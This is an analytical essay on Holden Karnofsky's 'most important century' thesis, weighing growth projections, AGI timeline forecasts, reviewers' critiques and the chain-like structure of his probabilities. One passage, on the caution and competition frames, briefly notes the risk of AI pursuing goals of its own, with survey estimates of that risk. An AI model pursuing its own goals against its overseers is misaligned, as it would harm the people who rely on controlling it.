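The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, which makes a sudden explosion seem unlikely. Karnofsky replies in his post *This Can't Go On* that the present rate cannot last. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 10⁷⁰ times as large. The galaxy has fewer atoms than that, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's. This is a strong argument against the current rate lasting forever, but it does not rule out thousands more years of growth at that rate.

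The case for a change this century rests on the longer history of economic growth, which has mostly sped up, as the loop between population and ideas would predict. David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, modeled that history and projected explosive growth (more than 30% a year) by 2043–2065. On this view, the steady growth of the past 200 years could be a "blip". Karnofsky warns against putting too much weight on the projection and uses it mainly to argue that explosive growth is not too strange to consider.

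A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the recent slowdown in economic growth is more than a brief dip. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and has since doubled three times, but by 2021 it was growing by only about 3% a year. Before this, apart from brief fluctuations, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings. The reader concluded that the highest growth rates may already have passed, and added that progress in computer hardware was slowing too.

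Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown was important and said he had taken it into account. Based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. His higher figure comes from evidence about AI itself. Growth history can therefore make someone more open to a forecast such as Cotra's, but it cannot replace that forecast. Roodman's earliest date is still 17 years away, so events have not yet tested his projection.

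Davidson examined the same question in a separate report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He considered the long acceleration in growth and the two centuries of stable growth, and judged both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. He also found a reasonable economic case that sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of Cotra's report and both of Davidson's, but not of Roodman's. Karnofsky acknowledges "significant points of disagreement" but writes that the hypothesis "seems to have survived" and that he believes it more strongly than before.

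Other funders were relying on the same research. In September 2022 Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed their minds. (The fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, soon went bankrupt.) Beckstead put the odds of artificial general intelligence at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and he cited Davidson's 8% as one of his reasons. The blogger Nostalgebraist replied that many of the reviewers Open Philanthropy had already paid disagreed strongly with the reports, and that if those reviews had changed so little, it was hard to know what a new critic could usefully write.

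Nostalgebraist thought all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report were strongly negative. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote that a figure of 7.3% was far too precise for such a vague question. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. Robin Hanson trusted such a simple model more for medians than for the small probabilities of early arrival that were its main output.

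The economists who reviewed the growth report disagreed more directly with its conclusion. Ben Jones called growth of 30% a year "very unlikely", though he gave no probability and acknowledged that he might be wrong. Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at "Like 0% low", because he expected limits on output and demand to constrain growth if productivity rose that fast. Paul Gaggl accepted that such growth was possible but doubted that it could last. Aschenbrenner and Ege Erdil, then a forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus, also reviewed the report and found little to dispute.

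Davidson answered that he had published a response to each review, and that Nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound more critical than they were. Hájek, Strasser and Halpern had objected to how precise his estimate was but had not said it was too high, and Halpern had called the report the most serious attempt of its kind. Davidson agreed that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. But Jones had praised the report as balanced and clear, which Davidson took as a sign that it had not missed a major consideration.

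Davidson is right about the priors, since criticizing false precision does not make AI less likely. Nostalgebraist has the stronger argument on growth. Two of the three academic economists rejected the possibility that the report was defending, so "survived" is too favorable a description. But their doubts are much more relevant to how fast the whole economy could grow than to when AI will be able to do research.

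More generally, Karnofsky responds that nobody is yet an expert on these questions, which span computer science, neuroscience, economics and history. He sympathizes with people who find the discussion small and insular, but thinks waiting for a mature field to reach agreement could waste decades. He compares the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence pointed to something big that institutions were not used to handling.

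### Forecasts in 2026

Many people who follow AI closely now expect it to automate research much sooner than Karnofsky did. Cotra has since joined METR, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts. She made predictions for 2026 on January 14. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already looked "much too conservative".

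Others also revised their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

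These milestones concern software and AI research, so they are narrower than PASTA. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses rapid growth in AI revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts current forecasts for artificial general intelligence between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later forecasts now come mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to prove fruitless. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which is at least a decade after the 2040s.

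## Whether the argument is a chain or a set of separate lines

Many forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner, but this strengthens only one step of Karnofsky's argument. Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, he would still have to show that humans would then stop being the main force in world events, and that a stable galaxy-wide civilization would follow. If the argument is a chain, every step must hold, but if it is a set of separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, the conclusion can still hold if one of them fails. The roadmap on Cold Takes does not use Karnofsky's 2014 terms, sequence thinking and cluster thinking, so applying either one to the series is an interpretation.

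### Three steps multiplied

Karnofsky gives odds of about 2/3 for transformative AI by 2100, at least 1/2 for humans then losing their central role, and at least 1/2 for a stable galaxy-wide civilization after that. Multiplying the first two gives at least 1/3 for the claim about humanity, and multiplying all three gives at least 1/6 for the claim about the galaxy. His estimate of 15–30% that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" covers roughly the same range.

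Halving any step halves every result that depends on it. If the second step had a chance of 1/4, the results would be 1/6 and 1/12. Halving all three steps would leave the claim about the galaxy at 1/48, or about 2%. Changing only the timing has a smaller effect, even between the lowest and highest forecasts for 2100 in Karnofsky's table:

| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | Humans no longer the main force | Stable galaxy-wide civilization |
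|---|---|---|
| 20% (semi-informative priors) | 10% | 5% |
| About 67% (Karnofsky) | 33% | 17% |
| 80% (biological anchors) | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

These results are much less fragile than Hanson's ten-step case for cryonics, but one badly wrong step could still make them badly wrong. Lock-in is the most likely to be that step, since Karnofsky concedes that he had little research to support it. If the probability of the last step were 1% instead of 50%, the probability of the claim about the galaxy would fall to 1 in 300, while that of the claim about humanity would stay at 1 in 3.

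Karnofsky also described the argument as a chain in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He made three claims: a galaxy-wide civilization is possible eventually, automation could shrink the wait from 100,000 years to ten years or even one, and the right kind of AI looks likely this century. "When you put those three together," he said, this is "a crazy century". He gives no separate probability for the second claim, although his later guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes calls it the "most central point" of the series. The multiplication includes it only implicitly, in the step from transformative AI to a world that humans no longer run. Anyone who thinks that experiments, factories and regulators will slow research would give that step a lower probability, however soon the AI arrives.

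In the same interview, he mentioned the view that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of the same work. He said he was "not really sure it does", and that Open Philanthropy was acting on a "really good chance". So unlike the sequence thinker with the space charity, he was not relying on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability.

### From an important century to a priority

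Getting from the hypothesis to a decision to work on AI takes two more steps. The first is Karnofsky's belief, included in the roadmap, that the possibility gets too little attention and investment, particularly from people who want to improve the world. The second, which a later summary on Cold Takes lists among the series' key points, is that people alive today can affect huge numbers of future people, *if* they can work out which actions help. Karnofsky does not quantify either step.

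In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky calls the condition about influence a "big if", because many actions could make things better or worse. This makes influence harder to handle than the other steps. Suppose an action has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help, and at 50–50 the expected benefit is zero.

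Karnofsky describes two frames for the problem, which often lead to opposite actions. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing PASTA in a rush, so it makes sense to build trust between major powers and discourage heavy investment in AI. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who gets PASTA first, so it makes sense to speed up countries or companies that seem likely to use it well. The choice depends partly on how hard it is to keep AI from pursuing goals of its own, and specialists disagree enormously about that. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that such problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

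He responds as a cluster thinker would. In the collected edition on Cold Takes, he puts "serious weight on both frames", though he worries that people will overrate competition. He recommends "robustly helpful" actions that look good on either view. His recommendations are therefore less fragile than his forecast, because a person can act on them without deciding which frame is right.

### Several lines of evidence for one step

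The timing step also looks like cluster thinking, because it rests on several kinds of evidence, which Karnofsky summarizes in one table after stating his overall odds. If the projection from economic history turned out to be worthless, the evidence in the other rows would remain.

But the rows serve different purposes. Only the survey and biological anchors appear under the heading of probability estimates for transformative AI. Karnofsky uses the others to decide how much evidence such an estimate needs. The semi-informative priors, for example, give a 20% chance by 2100 before anyone looks at the details of AI. Raising that to two in three means multiplying the odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1. On MacAskill's scale, two just-significant trials would provide slightly more evidence than that. The priors reduce the further evidence needed, but most of the support for the higher probability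 must still come from the survey and biological anchors.

Karnofsky's argument that every view of humanity's future is "wild" also lowers the burden of proof. Under regression to normality, the rule Karnofsky described on the GiveWell blog, a strange conclusion needs unusually robust support, partly because it conflicts with conventional wisdom. That conflict counts for less if every alternative is strange too. But the rule is mainly about strange actions, and a strange belief doesn't always lead to one. Someone who expects humans to spread through the galaxy in 100,000 years can still fund vaccines, which is a normal thing to do. The case for moving large sums into AI therefore needs robust support even if every view of the future is strange.

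The lines of evidence are also less separate than they look in the table. Six of its nine main sources are Open Philanthropy reports, and Karnofsky discloses his connection to the organization. The estimate of the brain's computing power is an input to biological anchors, and the report on explosive growth reuses much of Roodman's analysis. If the people involved shared a mistaken assumption, it could affect several rows. The survey of AI researchers is the most independent of the forecasts, but Karnofsky doubts that the respondents had thought hard about the question.

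In the roadmap, Karnofsky calls biological anchors "the main factor" in his forecasts. Cotra thought estimates from about 2% to 45% for 2036 could be defensible, so his most influential line of evidence is also very uncertain. A cluster thinker would normally limit the weight of such a line. Karnofsky partly does this by using it as a rough bound and lowering his odds somewhat, but the other rows do not support a two-in-three chance without biological anchors or the survey.

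### A test of the numbers

In 2022, a group of volunteers red-teamed the table, meaning they deliberately looked for weaknesses in it. Their reading of the three sources that give probabilities by date (the survey, biological anchors and the semi-informative priors) essentially matched Karnofsky's. They then fitted curves to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100 and combined the curves. One combination gave about 19% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100, compared with Karnofsky's figures of more than 10%, about 50% and about 67%. They concluded that his forecasts were reasonable and that he had chosen representative sources.

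Their main complaint was that Karnofsky had not explained how he got from the table to his own odds, or how much weight he gave each source. The weighting matters more than the close match suggests. A plain average of their three curves gives about 17%, 31% and 56%. Giving biological anchors four-fifths of the weight and the priors one-fifth gives 68% by 2100, which is almost exactly Karnofsky's figure. Many other combinations would give the same result.

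Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is higher than the volunteers' fitted curves, which give at most 42%. The gap is mostly due to a flaw in the curves. The volunteers fitted them using only the figures for 2036 and 2100, so the curves miss that biological anchors and the survey both reach 50% by about 2060. The exercise is good evidence that Karnofsky reported his sources fairly, but it provides little evidence about whether the sources are right, because the volunteers relied on the same reports and did not analyze the outside reviews.

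### Is the claim clear enough to test?

A harsher critic thought that checking individual numbers missed a more basic problem. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the critic objected that Karnofsky never defines "importance" in a way that lets anyone compare two centuries. Without a measure or clear criterion, nobody can show that this century fails to qualify. The critic had read drafts of the series as a new research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was surprised that so many clever colleagues accepted an unusual worldview based on informal arguments.

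The critic also thought the claim shifts. Karnofsky first says this "could" be the most important century, gives that a probability of 15–30% several posts later, and ends by saying the general idea would be importantly right even if the title were wrong. A reader can agree with a vague version and come away feeling persuaded of a much stronger one.

Vivid detail can have a similar effect. Digital people, an economic explosion and settlements across the galaxy make the story feel more complete, but a story that requires all of them is less likely than one that requires only some. Repeated reminders that the present is "wild" may make readers more willing to accept surprising claims without making those claims more probable. Great uncertainty about when AI will arrive also means it could arrive very late.

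The charge about hidden detail applies more to the slogan than to the numbers. Karnofsky states the conditional probabilities, and anyone can multiply them. He also gives two meanings of "most important", and the one about humanity includes a fairly clear event in which humans stop being the main force in the world. But he lacks a way to show that people living through that event have more influence than people in any other century. The point about wildness is correct, but Karnofsky has other grounds for his starting odds, such as how recently civilization and AI research began.

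Several readers defended the series. One pointed out that the critic had quoted Karnofsky as promising "as much rigor as possible" in the blog posts, when Karnofsky was describing the attitude he had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. The critic replied that Karnofsky still implied he had examined the thesis with that attitude. Another reader thought it unfair to judge accessible posts as if they were philosophy papers, and wanted the critic to build the strongest version of the argument and then refute it.

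A third reader answered that this was Karnofsky's job, since he was asking people to raise their probability from a prior of about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5. That overstates the jump, because Karnofsky rejects that prior and starts from about 1 in 1,000. But the reader was right that the job was Karnofsky's, because a critic can reasonably ask for a precise claim before trying to refute it.

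### "Most important" or "really, really big"

Another commenter on the forum agreed that AI could transform the world this century but disliked the label "most important century". The commenter argued that if AI causes a change as big as the Industrial Revolution, and several more changes of that size follow before a stable galactic civilization exists, the chance that this century is the most important might be ten times lower, with little effect on what people should do now. The commenter preferred the claim that "AI will be really, really big" to the claim that it will be bigger than anything that comes afterwards.

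A second commenter replied that AI does not have to be the biggest change for this century to be the most important. AI could speed up progress so much that many of the later revolutions also happen this century, which would then be the most important because of everything that happened in it. Similarly, the thousand years after the Industrial Revolution are likely to be the most important millennium whether or not AI matters more than steam power.

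Karnofsky replied that he had tried to distinguish the two claims by giving them different probabilities. He had considered the milder phrase "extraordinarily important century" but thought it understated the claim. He accepted that the literal claim could be false while the spirit of the series was right. The commenter also suggested that earlier periods, such as the world wars or the Cold War, might have offered better chances to influence AI. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions so long before the transition were too chaotic to predict.

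The "really, really big" claim requires transformative AI and large consequences, and the claim about the galaxy also requires lock-in, which the first commenter considered less likely than Karnofsky did. The smaller claim is usually enough for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, and it is easier to defend because it has fewer steps. Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy matters most to people comparing AI with other enormous causes, because the size of the future at stake could decide the comparison.

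### Acting before experts agree

Karnofsky imagines a skeptic who suspects self-delusion, feels unable to judge the arguments, and decides to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts reach a consensus like the one on climate change. He has sometimes felt this way, but gives three reasons not to wait.

Karnofsky argues that waiting for experts to study the hypothesis could take too long. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, he says, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions. He also cites Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. If experts with devastating objections are ignoring the hypothesis because it seems silly, making it better known may be the only way to hear from them. He says this would be a sensible next step even if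 his only goal were to find out that he was wrong.

His last reason is that someone who refuses every idea without expert backing will never be early to an important one. He accepts some risk of self-delusion "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most". This is close to Wiblin's 2014 objection to cluster thinking, which he feared would fail when the most was at stake.

The second reason supports publishing the hypothesis more than spending money on it, and even publishing may not attract good criticism. The harsh critic argued that vague work is so tiring to refute that capable people leave it alone, and supporters then mistake their silence for approval. The red team said forecasts that AI is close could also lead companies or governments to race for it and neglect safety, though it thought Karnofsky's dates were more likely to make people expect AI later than to make them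 expect it sooner.

The critic also used an argument by Philip Trammell about why popular disbelief can be informative. If an argument has ten steps and a tenth of the remaining readers reject each one, about 35% will accept the conclusion. Believers can then truthfully say that most people who considered each skeptic's objection rejected it, even though most readers reject the argument as a whole. This applies to the parts of the series that form a chain. It is less of a problem for the timing evidence, because someone can reject the growth projection and still accept the cost estimate.

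Karnofsky's third reason is harder to dismiss, but it applies to other causes too. He acknowledges that many people have claimed galaxy-sized stakes for their work and that most of them must be wrong. One reader added that skeptics may be thinking of the many religious groups that expected an unseen force to sweep society away. Karnofsky would judge this claim by whether it has better arguments, or more trustworthy people behind it, than the others. Judging the arguments requires returning to the evidence for each step.

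### What Karnofsky has said since

By 2025, Karnofsky was more confident that people could do something useful. Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reports that AI safety work once consisted mostly of theorizing and persuading others to care, and that Karnofsky now sees many concrete projects for people with all kinds of skills. Karnofsky still called the arrival of advanced AI "maybe humanity's most important event ever". His account strengthens the step about influence, but he is no longer a neutral source. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is a cofounder. In 2021 he had warned that the competition frame attracts people partly because speeding up a particular AI company is lucrative and exciting. He works on safety policy at Anthropic, and he argues that only a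 frontier AI company can reduce risk in some ways.

Karnofsky returned to the series in August 2025 in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, a podcast interview about the limits of growth, the falling output of individual researchers and whether large numbers of AI systems could reverse that decline. According to an automated summary of the interview, he still thought the long-run growth trend could lead to an explosion or a collapse, and that AI safety was badly neglected. He emphasized the point at which AI can match the best human AI research teams, a narrower threshold than PASTA, and guessed that superintelligence would follow 6 to 12 months later. He also thought the outcome might be good even if society responded badly, for example if AI turned out to have humanlike values or if safety research advanced quickly in those months.
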